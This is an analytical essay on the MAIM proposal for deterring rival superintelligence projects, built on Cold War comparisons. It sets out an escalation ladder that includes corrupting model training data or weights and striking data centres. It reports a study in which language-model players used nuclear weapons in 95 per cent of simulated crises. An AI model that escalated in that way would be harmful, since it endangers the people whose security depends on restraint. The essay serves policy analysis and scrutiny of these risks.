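A larger error followed over intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which can carry nuclear warheads from one continent to another. The Soviet Union announced its first successful ICBM test in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October. In February 1959 Khrushchev declared that his country was mass-producing the missiles. Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection on the episode, recounts that CIA analysts accepted this claim as fact in a paper that June. Many Americans came to believe that a "missile gap" was opening in the Soviet Union's favour.

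The intelligence agencies knew that their evidence was poor, and their estimates differed widely.

| When the estimate was made | Who made it | Soviet ICBM launchers in 1961 |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1960 | The agencies jointly | 140–200 |
| Later in 1960 | Air Force | About 200 |
| Later in 1960 | Army and Navy | About 50 |
| June 1961 | The agencies jointly | 50–100 |
| September 1961 | Air Force | About 50 |
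| September 1961 | The other agencies | 10–25 |

The earliest of these figures comes from a *National Intelligence Estimate* in the State Department's published records. A 1963 estimate in the same records put the actual number at four launchers at one complex, not counting those at the test range. The first joint estimate was therefore at least 35 times too high. The missile had proved too cumbersome to deploy widely, and Soviet leaders had decided to wait for a better one.

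In August 1957 the CIA's U-2 spy plane, which flew higher than Soviet fighters could reach, photographed the test range at Tyuratam in Kazakhstan. But the U-2 could cover only a small part of the Soviet Union, and Eisenhower stopped the flights for sixteen months at the height of the controversy, partly because of Soviet protests. On 1 May 1960 a Soviet missile brought down a U-2, and Khrushchev walked out of a summit in Paris two weeks later. Arnold warns that spying on AI projects could cause similar crises, especially because a spy checking on a rival's progress looks much like a spy stealing its secrets.

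Satellites could photograph far more of the Soviet Union without putting a pilot at risk. In August 1960 the first successful mission of the Corona programme returned more usable photographs of the country than all 24 U-2 flights, according to Bird and Bird. By the following summer, the pictures showed that many suspected missile sites were something else or were still under construction. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, had also reported that Khrushchev was bluffing. By September the June estimate was judged "probably too high", according to a memorandum in the State Department records.

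Later that month, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) lowered the number to between 10 and 25 launchers. Analysts thought they had good coverage of only a little more than half of the areas where the missiles were most likely to be, and two of the five known or possible complexes were in places they had not previously suspected. The Air Force still argued for a higher number. It is hard to prove that a rival has no more launchers, because they could be in places nobody has photographed.

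Accurate estimates depended on analysts' assumptions as well as on better photographs. British analysts, using much the same raw intelligence, had made more accurate ICBM estimates by starting from different assumptions. The highest American figures came from the Air Force, which could expect a larger budget if the Soviet threat was large. AI companies and armed forces that want more money have a similar reason to exaggerate a rival's progress.

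The satellites worked so well partly because analysts knew what to look for. They had photographed the launch pads at Tyuratam, and those at other sites looked very similar. A data centre has no comparable feature to show whether its chips are being used to answer customers' questions or to design the next model. Analysts could estimate how many chips a building holds from photographs of its size, power supply and cooling equipment, but the photographs would be much less useful for deciding whether to attack it.

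A false alarm under MAIM might also have a more dangerous outcome than the missile gap did. Americans who overestimated the Soviet force wanted more missiles of their own, but a government that overestimated a rival's AI project would have a reason to sabotage it.

### Open Skies

At a summit in Geneva in July 1955, Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange complete plans of their military establishments and let each other photograph them from the air. He hoped this would reduce the fear of surprise attack. Khrushchev dismissed it as a scheme for spying. The Soviet Union kept more secret, so it had more to lose from the exchange than the United States, where anyone could buy maps and read about military bases in the newspapers. A year later, the United States began photographing the Soviet Union from U-2 planes without its permission.

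President George H. W. Bush revived the idea in 1989, and members of NATO and the former Warsaw Pact signed the Open Skies Treaty in March 1992. The treaty took effect in 2002 and eventually had 34 members. A country that gave 72 hours' notice could fly an unarmed aircraft over another member's territory, with observers from the host country on board. The cameras could distinguish objects about 30 centimetres across, and every member could buy copies of the photographs.

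The treaty declined as relations with Russia worsened. Russia restricted flights over Kaliningrad, its territory between Poland and Lithuania, and near the border with Georgia. The United States left in November 2020, citing Russian violations, and Russia left in December 2021. Two months later it invaded Ukraine. Commercial satellites had photographed Russian troops gathering near the Ukrainian border, but several governments still doubted that Russia would attack.

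Hendrycks and colleagues compare mutual observation of AI projects to the Open Skies Treaty, which they say used unarmed flights to show that neither side was hiding missile deployments. This describes Eisenhower's offer better than the 1992 treaty. By 1992 the United States had been photographing Soviet missile sites from space for three decades, and inspectors were already visiting missile bases under a 1987 treaty. Open Skies flights mattered more for building trust and observing conventional forces in Europe. They probably most helped smaller countries that had no spy satellites and could now get their own pictures.

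A similar treaty for AI could still let countries without large intelligence services check what the leading powers are building. But it would reveal even less about an AI project than the original did about an army, because a camera can't photograph what a computer is doing.

### Three inspections or seven

Some activities can be checked only on the ground. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments abroad could usually detect explosions in the air or under water, but seismometers could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would need to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors. Daley (2026) recounts in *Proving the Negative* that Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Washington wanted seven.

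The dispute was partly a misunderstanding. Khrushchev believed that an American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had told a Soviet diplomat that two to four inspections would be enough, while Dean maintained that he had said eight to ten. Khrushchev later complained that he had persuaded his colleagues to accept three, and the Americans had then asked for more.

In a hypothetical example, better seismometers improve the chance of catching a secret test more than four extra inspections do. Suppose the instruments record 100 suspicious tremors in a year, five of which are secret tests, and inspectors choose sites at random. Three inspections would have a 14 per cent chance of finding at least one test, and seven would have a 31 per cent chance. If better seismometers could identify 80 of the tremors as earthquakes, leaving 20 suspicious ones, three inspections would have a 60 per cent chance and seven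 a 92 per cent chance.

No such calculation decided the matter in 1963. Daley describes each number as a political judgement about how much uncertainty a government should accept. More inspections would have given more assurance but also more opportunities for spying. The two governments also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty, so agreement on five visits might not have produced a complete ban. In August they signed a treaty that prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground, where both countries kept testing for more than 25 years.

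An AI agreement might likewise limit only what governments can observe from outside, such as giant new data centres, and leave out what they can't, such as whether AI systems are doing research without human direction. The limit would be enforceable, but it wouldn't cover the activity that MAIM is mainly meant to deter.

| Nuclear case | What observers had to identify | How they tried to do it | The AI equivalent |
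|---|---|---|---|
| The missile gap | Missile launchers | Aircraft, satellites and a spy | Chips and data centres, and the work they do |
| Open Skies | Troops, equipment and bases | Unarmed flights with shared photographs | Construction, power supplies and cooling equipment |
| The test ban | Explosions among earthquakes | Seismometers and proposed site visits | Forbidden training or research among ordinary computing |

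### The circularity objection

Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to help with this problem. They argue that a state that can disable its rival's projects can demand inspections, so it need not rely on spies alone when deciding whether an attack is justified. Abecassis, in an essay for MIRI, calls this circular. To make the threat, a state has to know when its rival has crossed the red line. If it can't know this without inspections, it needs them before it can make the threat that is supposed to obtain them.

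Abecassis sees one solution, which is for a state to demand access by threatening something it can already see, such as ordinary data centres or targets unconnected with AI. He considers this unprecedented and thinks states would have good reason to resist it as blackmail. Anything they revealed under pressure would also need careful checking.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the lax security and conspicuous data centres that make AI projects easy to sabotage also make them easier to spy on. Deterrence can therefore begin, they argue, with what each state can do alone and develop into a system of inspection as the methods improve. They add that poor visibility is a danger of any race to superintelligence, whether or not anyone adopts their proposals.

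These replies weaken the charge of circularity. A government can make a demand with incomplete knowledge. If it can see a huge data centre and has an informant inside the company, it can ask for access to the centre and treat a refusal as evidence. Observation also developed in stages during the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union first watched each other by satellite without permission, then in 1972 signed arms agreements in which each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites.

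But neither superpower obtained that view by threatening to attack missile factories. Cases where force came first are less encouraging. Iraq admitted inspectors with sweeping powers only after losing a war. Iran shut inspectors out after the bombing of June 2025, so outsiders now know less about its uranium than they did before. A state that threatens a rival to gain transparency, and then carries out the threat, may end up able to see less than before.

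The reply about lax security may not hold for long either. In December 2026 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that they had tightened security around their most capable models. This makes the models harder to steal, which Hendrycks and colleagues want, but it also makes it harder for foreign spies to see what the companies are doing. Poor visibility is dangerous in any race, even without MAIM, but it is more dangerous if governments have prepared attacks and expect to use them at short notice.

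### Verification in 2026

Proposals for inspecting AI projects are fairly detailed. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a summary of the case for MAIM, recommends treating advanced chips somewhat like the materials for nuclear weapons. States would keep records of who owns the chips, watch data centres around the clock with cameras that reveal tampering, and send inspectors inside. Software updates could add some security features to existing chips.

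Hendrycks and Khoja also mention checking where chips are. One method is to have a chip answer a coded message from a server at a known location. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the round trip takes at most 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away. This could reveal that a chip had been smuggled to another continent, but not what it was computing.

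Inspectors would need records from the data centre to learn what a rival is building. Daley imagines an agreement in which the United States and China declare in advance any training run that uses more than a set amount of computing power. Laboratories and cloud companies would keep records that nobody could alter undetected. A joint secretariat would compare these records with chip inventories and ask for access when the two did not match. Special hardware might confirm how a developer had used its chips without revealing the exact training method.

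Daley mainly warns that improvements can work against each other. Records detailed enough to reassure a rival may also reveal valuable secrets. Removing detail to protect those secrets leaves doubts that opponents of the agreement can use to demand more access. Better AI analysis makes cheating easier to detect but also lets an inspector infer more from the same records.

Daley thinks the bargain is most plausible when neither country expects a small lead to become permanent. A leader that expected a lasting monopoly would not want to give its rival warning. MAIM is based on the fear that a lead could become permanent, so it applies where voluntary monitoring is least likely. Supporters would answer that this is why a threat is necessary, since sabotage makes secrecy risky for the leader as well.

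As of December 2026, no public agreement gives the United States or China the right to inspect the other's AI projects. Trump and Xi's "joint guardrails" came without published details of how either country would check compliance. The closest thing to an inspection so far is probably METR's assessment of Anthropic, which left wide uncertainty even though the company cooperated. Foreign inspectors would probably get less help than METR did.

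### The cryptographic discoveries of 2026

In the months before December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each found weaknesses in cryptography now used on the internet. According to their joint statement of 5 December, they were working separately and testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and do not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public, but they moved up their own switch to those standards by years, to the first half of 2027.

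On 2 December the US National Security Agency revealed that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography in current use, and urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to change systems immediately. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed the next day that the discovery was new and valid. The agency had learned of it from the United States through classified channels (Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Two days later the companies described their part in the discovery. Neither they nor the governments named the algorithms.

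A state that could secretly break its rivals' encryption would have a considerable intelligence advantage, even if these particular weaknesses don't make that possible. But the companies found these weaknesses with general models during ordinary testing, so there was no distinctive building for a satellite to photograph. The companies also refused to say exactly when they found them, so a foreign analyst can't work out from public information how long the United States had known.

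There had been some warning. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described a serious attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature system, and a new attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither finding affected systems in use. A careful reader could have concluded that AI was becoming good at finding such weaknesses, but not that it had found any in the cryptography people relied on.

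Foreign intelligence services may have known more than the public did. If they had good sources inside either company, the episode would support Hendrycks and Khoja's confidence in espionage, but outsiders can't tell whether they had such sources. The United States has the same difficulty seeing what its rivals are building. The companies pointed out that American laboratories are not the only ones doing such research, and a Chinese developer that found the same weaknesses would not have to announce them.

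## Escalation after an attack on an AI project

A government that sabotages a rival's AI project must expect a response, whether or not it acted on good evidence. Hendrycks and colleagues want the major powers to clarify in advance what such an attack would mean. They propose an escalation ladder, a list of increasingly severe actions. They also want each state's readiness to sabotage to be common knowledge, which means that every government knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. A cyberattack on a training run should then look like a warning about AI rather than the start of a war.

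### The proposed rungs

| Rung | What the attacker does | How the victim might misread it |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Finds out what the rival is building | As preparation for sabotage |
| Covert sabotage | Uses insiders or hackers to corrupt training data or model weights, or tampers with chip factories | As an ordinary technical failure |
| Overt cyberattack | Disables cooling systems or nearby power plants | As an attack on the public electricity supply |
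| Physical strikes | Hits data centres with missiles or other weapons | As the first blow of a general war |
| Wider hostilities | Threatens targets unrelated to AI, or turns to conventional and nuclear threats | As a bid to defeat the country, not just to stop its project |

Hendrycks and colleagues think physical strikes will probably be unnecessary, because cyberattacks can disrupt a project with much less diplomatic damage.

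The ladder ranks attacks by method, but a victim may care more about their effects. Hackers who shut down a power plant could black out a city and its hospitals, while a missile that hit an isolated data centre at night might kill very few people. The two lowest rungs are also hard to distinguish. A security team that finds foreign malware in a data centre's cooling controls often can't tell whether the intruders meant to spy or to sabotage something later, since both require the same access.

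People seem to treat hacking as less serious, even when the harm is the same. In survey experiments published in 2019, Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider asked Americans how their country should respond to attacks that differed in method but not in effect. Support for escalating was much weaker after a cyberattack than after the other attacks. This is encouraging for MAIM, although the respondents were members of the public, not leaders who thought their country's survival was at stake.

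### Kahn's forty-four rungs

The best-known escalation ladder comes from Herman Kahn, a former RAND strategist who co-founded the Hudson Institute. In *On Escalation* (1965) he listed 44 rungs, from an "ostensible crisis" to "spasm or insensate war", in which each side fires everything it has.

Kahn wanted to show American officials how many choices lay between giving in and all-out war. He called the ladder a metaphor and expected states to skip rungs, stay on one for a long time or climb back down. He meant it to help planners on one side think, and he didn't offer it to Moscow as a set of rules.

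Kahn's escalation ladder has 44 rungs, 24 of them above his threshold for nuclear use. The MAIM ladder of Hendrycks and colleagues covers that range with a single rung, wider hostilities. Kahn also thought both superpowers might treat each other's home territory as off limits even during a limited nuclear war elsewhere. On his ladder, the first attack on the enemy's homeland comes at rung 26. A missile strike on a data centre in Virginia or Inner Mongolia would be such an attack, and on the MAIM ladder it can happen before any fighting elsewhere.

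Kahn may have put homeland attacks too high on his escalation ladder. In May 2025 India and Pakistan fired missiles at targets inside each other's territory for four days and then agreed to a ceasefire, so a strike on a nuclear-armed rival's soil doesn't have to end in nuclear war. But India and Pakistan had been through several earlier crises and had some idea of what the other would tolerate. The United States and China have no such experience with attacks on data centres.

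Kahn also used the term "escalation dominance" for the position of a state that would do better than its rival at the next level of a conflict, and so has less to fear from escalating. A state that sabotages a rival's AI project needs a similar advantage. The United States has more of the world's largest AI data centres than China does, so it could have more to lose in an exchange of cyberattacks on such centres, even if its hackers were better.

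### Whether rivals ever shared a ladder

Hendrycks and colleagues write that nuclear rivals "once mapped each rung" on the way to a launch in order to limit misunderstandings. They cite no source for this, and American and Soviet officials are not known to have done it together. Kahn and other American strategists drew up their escalation ladders without Soviet help, and Soviet military writers generally denied that a nuclear war could stay limited.

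McNamara came closest to proposing a shared rule. In a June 1962 speech in Ann Arbor, Michigan, he said that in a nuclear war the United States would aim at Soviet forces and try to spare Soviet cities, which would give Moscow a reason to spare American ones. Soviet spokesmen rejected this as an attempt to make nuclear war acceptable.

The two governments had more success with practical agreements about communication and accidents. They set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow in 1963. In 1971 they promised to notify each other of nuclear accidents and of unidentified objects detected by their warning systems. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 set rules for how captains should behave near the other side's ships and banned mock attacks on them, and naval officers from both countries met every year to discuss breaches. These arrangements covered a few dangerous situations near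 the bottom of any escalation ladder, and they didn't require the two sides to agree on the steps above.

A signal can be misunderstood even if one side has explained it in advance. During the Cuban missile crisis, the American navy planned to drop small practice depth charges to tell Soviet submarines to surface. Washington sent Moscow a description of the procedure, but the submarine crews apparently never received it. On 27 October 1962, American destroyers dropped the charges near the submarine B-59, which carried a nuclear torpedo. According to Vadim Orlov, an officer on board, the captain thought war might have started and ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo before other officers calmed him. Some of Orlov's former colleagues dispute this account. An explanation sent between governments could easily fail to reach the right people again if engineers at a private company were the first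 to discover a cyberattack.

The Vietnam War is a larger test of graduated pressure. From March 1965 the Johnson administration bombed North Vietnam in measured steps, with pauses to show that it would stop if Hanoi gave way. North Vietnamese leaders responded by moving supplies, building up air defences and sending more troops south. Hendrycks and Khoja propose that states apply escalating interventions to show growing discomfort. Their proposal depends on a rival reading the steps correctly and caring less about its AI project than North Vietnamese leaders cared about winning the war.

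American and Chinese officials still misread each other in crisis simulations. *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* (Swaine, 2026) describes a closed-door simulation in which the American team thought it was signalling restraint, while the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. A published escalation ladder might have helped if both teams had believed it.

The two governments now have opportunities to discuss a shared list of responses to sabotage, though neither has published anything resembling one. Lonergan (2026) notes in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that AI was among the topics planned for Xi's visit to the White House in September 2026. It came up again in Shenzhen in November. Rules for a few specific situations, like those for ships at sea, would be a more modest start, and such rules have a better record.

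### How a victim might respond

Iran did not go to war after the Stuxnet worm sabotaged one of its nuclear plants. In August 2012, two years after the worm was discovered, malware wiped about 30,000 computers at Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, and over the following year attackers repeatedly overloaded the websites of American banks. American officials blamed Iran for both. If they were right, Iran responded to the sabotage by attacking businesses, including one in a third country. An escalation ladder that lists only attacks on AI projects would leave out this kind of response.

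In June 2025, after American aircraft bombed its enrichment plants, Iran fired missiles at an American air base in Qatar. It gave enough warning for the base to prepare, nobody died, and a ceasefire followed within about a day. The two countries limited the exchange through intermediaries, without an agreed escalation ladder. But in the war of 2026, Iran attacked targets across the Gulf, including the Amazon data centres.

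A stronger state could also try to deter the sabotage itself by threatening retaliation, as Wildeford and Delaney describe. One side would then be threatening sabotage if the project continues, while the other threatens retaliation if the sabotage happens. The two threats can't both succeed, and neither government can be sure which of them will back down.

For the United States, such a threat could in principle include nuclear weapons. In the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the official statement of American nuclear policy, the Pentagon wrote that the country would consider using nuclear weapons only in extreme circumstances, which could include "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks". Its examples were attacks on civilians or infrastructure in the United States or allied countries, and attacks on nuclear forces and the systems that control them or warn of an attack. The passage neither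 names nor excludes cyberattacks. In the 2022 review, the Biden administration kept the option for a narrow range of high-consequence attacks.

Wildeford and Delaney are therefore right that American policy left room for a nuclear response, though few attacks on an AI project would qualify. A spoiled training run clearly would not, but strikes that destroyed many data centres at once might, as might a cyberattack that brought down a regional power grid to stop one data centre. China has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, which would rule out a nuclear response to conventional strikes, but American planners would hesitate to rely on that promise while bombing Chinese territory.

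The danger is greater if a data centre also serves the armed forces. In December 2022 the Pentagon gave Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle cloud-computing contracts worth up to $9 billion in total, and in 2025 it hired several leading AI developers directly. An attacker aiming at a training run could interrupt military work in the same building without knowing it was there. Nuclear and conventional forces that share command systems pose a similar problem, which strategists call "entanglement", because an attack on one looks like an attack on the other. A RAND study concludes that the risks of sharing nuclear command systems are manageable, and that complete separation would not guarantee safety. A government could likewise keep its most sensitive work out of large AI data centres and tell its rivals that it had done so, but they would have to trust that claim without being able to check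 it.

American analysts have begun to discuss the higher levels of escalation in public. In 2026 Jacob Stokes wrote that in some circumstances the United States should consider military strikes on the data centres that train and run a Chinese AGI, possibly before China had finished building it. Officials would have to choose targets and weapons and weigh the risk of a general war.

### Attacking too soon

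Days after "Superintelligence Strategy" appeared, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, warned that a government with poor intelligence about a rival's progress might attack too early, even if the rival really was working on superintelligence. Suppose a government thinks a recursion is six months away when it is three years away. An attack now would delay a project that is not yet dangerous, expose the attacker's methods and give the rival a reason to repair its defences before the project becomes dangerous.

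A government with covert access to a rival's computers also has a reason to use it early, because it may lose that access at the next security upgrade. Nuclear planners faced much the same pressure when they feared losing their missiles to a first strike. The better a developer becomes at finding intruders, the stronger this pressure will be in the last months before its defences are complete.

The RAND analysts also called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this description better fits the bid for superintelligence, and that sabotage is self-defence against a state seeking total dominance. They expect international norms to change once governments understand the stakes, and point out that MAD would have seemed absurd in 1930.

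Norms can change, but international reactions to preventive attacks have been mixed. Israel called the Osirak raid self-defence, and the UN Security Council condemned it unanimously, with the United States voting in favour. Israel's raid in Syria drew few complaints, but Israel had said nothing in public and Syria denied that it had been building a reactor. Escalation depends most on how the victim sees the attack. Whatever the attacker calls it, a government that regards its data centres as ordinary commerce will see an attack on them as aggression.

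### The nuclear danger in the race itself

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a race would raise the risk of nuclear war even without a policy of sabotage. Fear of a rival's dominance could lead to preventive war, and they describe three other ways in which AI could weaken nuclear deterrence:

- Swarms of autonomous weapons could do great damage without clearly crossing a nuclear red line, or could knock out command systems very quickly.
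- A state that feared a rival could find its missiles and submarines, even mistakenly, might keep its weapons ready for immediate launch.
- Armed forces that rely on AI for decisions could have less time to notice errors or use a hotline. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that well-designed systems might instead make decisions more reliable.

A race makes all of this worse because it leaves governments less time to negotiate and less patience for safety. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also expect states that fall behind to consider sabotage or missile strikes. They see this as a further reason not to race, since a leading state that faces such attacks is less likely to gain the dominance it wants.

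They illustrate the choice with a table of payoffs in which only the ranking matters. Each country gets 3 if both hold back, 4 if it races alone and 0 if only its rival races. If both race, each gets 2 in the version they attribute to supporters of a race, and 1 once they allow for the added dangers. This change doesn't remove the incentive to race, because 4 is still better than 3 and 1 is better than 0. If the threat of sabotage lowered the payoff for racing alone below 3, mutual restraint would become stable. But mutual racing would be stable too, so each country would still need some confidence that the other was holding back.

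Hendrycks and Khoja make a similar point in defence of MAIM, arguing that critics such as Rehman and colleagues blame the proposal for the dangers of any race to superintelligence. They say poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would push frightened governments towards attacks even if no one had written about MAIM, and that clear escalation ladders, talks and inspections should make those attacks less likely and less confusing.

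One formal model supports the first part of this argument. In RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, the United States and China would both grow fastest by cooperating, but the dominant outcome is mutual sabotage. Adding decisive new weapons or the possibility of preemptive strikes to the model makes the rivalry less stable. The model starts from a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so mutual sabotage follows from the assumed payoffs. The model shows that the argument is coherent, but not whether real governments have those payoffs.

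Rendall and colleagues think policymakers with no experience of AGI may dismiss it as science fiction. They also find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless. Policymakers' complacency could be bad for AI safety, but it would make a preventive war less likely.

### What would show that MAIM reduces the danger

MAIM's effect on the risk of war depends heavily on what governments would do without it. Suppose that without MAIM there is a 60 per cent chance that some state bids for superintelligence, and a 10 per cent chance that a bid leads to war, because rivals mostly watch and protest. The overall chance of war is then 6 per cent. Suppose also that under MAIM a bid would lead to war 20 per cent of the time, because rivals are ready to attack. Even without a bid, there would be a 1 per cent chance that a mistaken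 attack starts a war.

| Chance of a bid under MAIM | War after a bid | War after a mistaken attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | 4.0 per cent | 0.8 per cent | 4.8 per cent |
| 40 per cent | 8.0 per cent | 0.6 per cent | 8.6 per cent |

With these invented numbers, MAIM reduces the risk of war only if it cuts the chance of a bid from 60 per cent to about 26 per cent or lower. But if rivals would attack just as readily without MAIM, as Hendrycks and Khoja believe, a bid leads to war 20 per cent of the time either way. The risk without MAIM is then 12 per cent, and almost any reduction in bids is an improvement. (The comparison leaves out the harm from a successful bid, which Hendrycks and colleagues consider at least as serious.)

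The claim that MAIM adds stability needs evidence that states would attack AI projects anyway. The restraint of the United States in 1964 and the Soviet Union in 1969 counts against this, while the attacks on Iran count for it, at least for weaker targets. The claim also needs evidence that a known threat discourages bids for AI dominance, and that rivals who understand the escalation ladder handle attacks better. Hendrycks and Khoja give reasons to expect both, but cite no case of either.

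MAIM could also change how likely states are to attack. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash examine what might lead a state to start a war over AGI. According to a passage from a RAND version of the research, quoted in the newsletter Import AI, the odds of war are highest if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for whoever gets it first. Supporters of MAIM want governments to understand these dangers. If they succeed, their warnings could make both the threat of sabotage more credible and preventive war more tempting. Supporters can reply that AI progress will soon convince governments anyway, and that it is better for the warnings to come with a plan.

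### Evidence from tabletop games

Since nobody has openly attacked a frontier AI project to stop it, tabletop games provide some of the only evidence about how people might behave. In Intelligence Rising, teams usually play governments, such as those of China and the United States, and leading AI companies. Its developers drew their conclusions from 43 games over four years. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports their finding that a race generally emerges and that governments which see themselves falling behind sometimes use military action to stop the leader from deploying transformative AI. This supports the view that the race itself can lead to attacks, because the players thought of them without needing a doctrine of sabotage. However, the reported finding does not specify how often this happened, and the conclusions rest on facilitators' observations of games that were not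 controlled experiments.

RAND has run a series of exercises in which participants advise the American government after AGI appears. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a scenario in which participants who thought AGI would give the first country to have it an advantage wanted a more aggressive response. That response would have required the government to bypass its usual procedures. This fits Burdette and Demelash's analysis, and it suggests that the people most willing to escalate may also be the most willing to skip the deliberation that is supposed to keep escalation under control.

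War games can correctly predict outcomes that officials would prefer not to hear about. In the Pentagon's 1964 Sigma war games, bombing North Vietnam failed to make its leaders give in and drew the United States further into the war. The Johnson administration began the bombing the next year. But a game can also mislead if its designers build in the wrong assumptions. Few games are repeated often enough to produce reliable statistics, because human players are expensive to assemble and vary a great deal.

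AI players would make wargames easier to repeat. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), League and Dawson ran a game in which AI systems played two nuclear powers with a border dispute. They call for a scientific programme to calibrate such players, because nobody yet knows why they escalate. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (AI Frontiers, 2026) discusses a King's College London study that shows why calibration is needed. Language models used nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the study's simulated crises, whereas human leaders have faced several nuclear crises since 1945 without using the weapons in any of them.

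A war game could test the common-knowledge claim fairly directly. Organisers could give many groups of experienced American and Chinese players the same crisis, let half the groups agree on an escalation ladder beforehand, and compare how often a cyberattack on a data centre led to open fighting. The players would still know the war was imaginary, but the comparison would show whether agreeing on a ladder helped them interpret each other's moves.

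## Staying vulnerable by agreement or becoming resilient

A saboteur can use an escalation ladder only while it can reach its rival's AI projects. Hendrycks and colleagues expect some states to try to put their projects out of reach, and they want governments to agree to keep them vulnerable. They argue that mutual assured destruction also had to be maintained. In their account, the superpowers saw that missile defences could upset the balance, so they agreed in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty to stay vulnerable.

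### Why missile defence looked dangerous

McNamara proposed limits on missile defences to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967. According to Wikipedia's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*, he argued that a defence could set off an arms race and might even provoke a first strike against the country that built it. Kosygin rejected this reasoning.

An example with invented numbers shows why a defence could provoke an attack. Countries A and B have 1,000 warheads each, and A builds 300 interceptors, each able to stop one warhead. If B attacks first with all its warheads, 700 get through and A is ruined. But if A attacks first and destroys 80 per cent of B's warheads, B can retaliate with only 200, and A can stop them all. The interceptors therefore help A most if it strikes first. B knows this, so it has a reason to fire in a crisis before it loses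 its weapons, and to build more of them in calmer times. To land 100 warheads in retaliation, B would need an arsenal of 2,000, compared with 500 if A had no defence.

### The treaty and its end

Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the treaty in Moscow on 26 May 1972. They agreed not to build nationwide defences, which, according to the State Department's analysis, also ruled out radars that could serve as the base for one. Each country could defend two sites, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with up to 100 interceptors within a radius of 150 kilometres at each ("The World and Japan" Database, 1972). In the example, 100 interceptors would let half of B's 200 surviving warheads through. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the treaty was meant to leave each country open to the other's retaliatory missiles.

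In July 1974 the two governments signed a protocol that reduced the sites allowed to each from two to one. The Soviet Union kept its defence around Moscow. The United States had chosen to defend a silo field near Grand Forks, North Dakota, and shut that defence down in 1976, months after it became fully operational.

Even the small Moscow system led Britain to spend about £1 billion on Chevaline, a programme to help its submarine-launched missiles get past the interceptors.

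On 13 December 2001 President George W. Bush gave notice that the United States would leave the treaty, and the withdrawal took effect six months later, according to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*. Russia called the decision a mistake but said it did not feel threatened, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017). The day after the withdrawal took effect, Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, which would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads. In 2018 Vladimir Putin presented new nuclear weapons as an answer to American missile defences, although Russia might have built some of them anyway.

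Bush's stated reason for leaving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty was the danger of missiles from terrorists and "rogue states", not from Russia. McNamara had faced the same problem in 1967, when he announced a light American defence against China three months after warning Kosygin about missile defences. An agreement between two countries to stay vulnerable to each other also leaves them vulnerable to everyone else. This problem is worse for AI, because far more people can hack a data centre than launch a nuclear missile.

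The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty lasted thirty years, which is good evidence that rivals can agree to stay vulnerable. But the missile defences of 1972 were expensive and worked poorly, so neither superpower gave up much by limiting them. The arms race also continued, with both sides adding thousands of warheads in the decade after signing.

### An agreement not to bury data centres

The AI version would be an understanding that states will not bury or heavily protect their largest data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja advise states only to avoid protection that a rival could see as a drastic escalation. The commenter who replied to Wildeford and Delaney's essay goes further, suggesting that states might agree to keep their computers concentrated in a few places even when they no longer need to. A state could also enforce part of the arrangement alone by threatening to sabotage any large underground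 data centre that a rival starts to build.

A ban on burying data centres would be easier to monitor than a ban on an intelligence recursion. The ABM Treaty's limits on radars worked because large radars took years to build and were hard to hide. In 1983 American satellites found one under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow it. The Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989 and dismantled the radar. A huge excavation would probably be just as conspicuous, and its cost and slow construction would give rivals time to object. But satellites would not detect better software security, and a developer that spread its chips across many ordinary buildings could claim commercial reasons for doing so.

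A missile interceptor is only useful for stopping missiles, but a data centre earns money and runs services that people depend on. Its owner wants backup power, guards, fire protection and spare capacity elsewhere, all of which also make sabotage harder. The Emirates began planning to disperse their data centres after Iranian drone attacks, and a government worried about American or Chinese superintelligence could not easily object to similar precautions. The United States and China would have to agree on how much protection is normal, and that level would change whenever a third country or a criminal group found a new way to attack.

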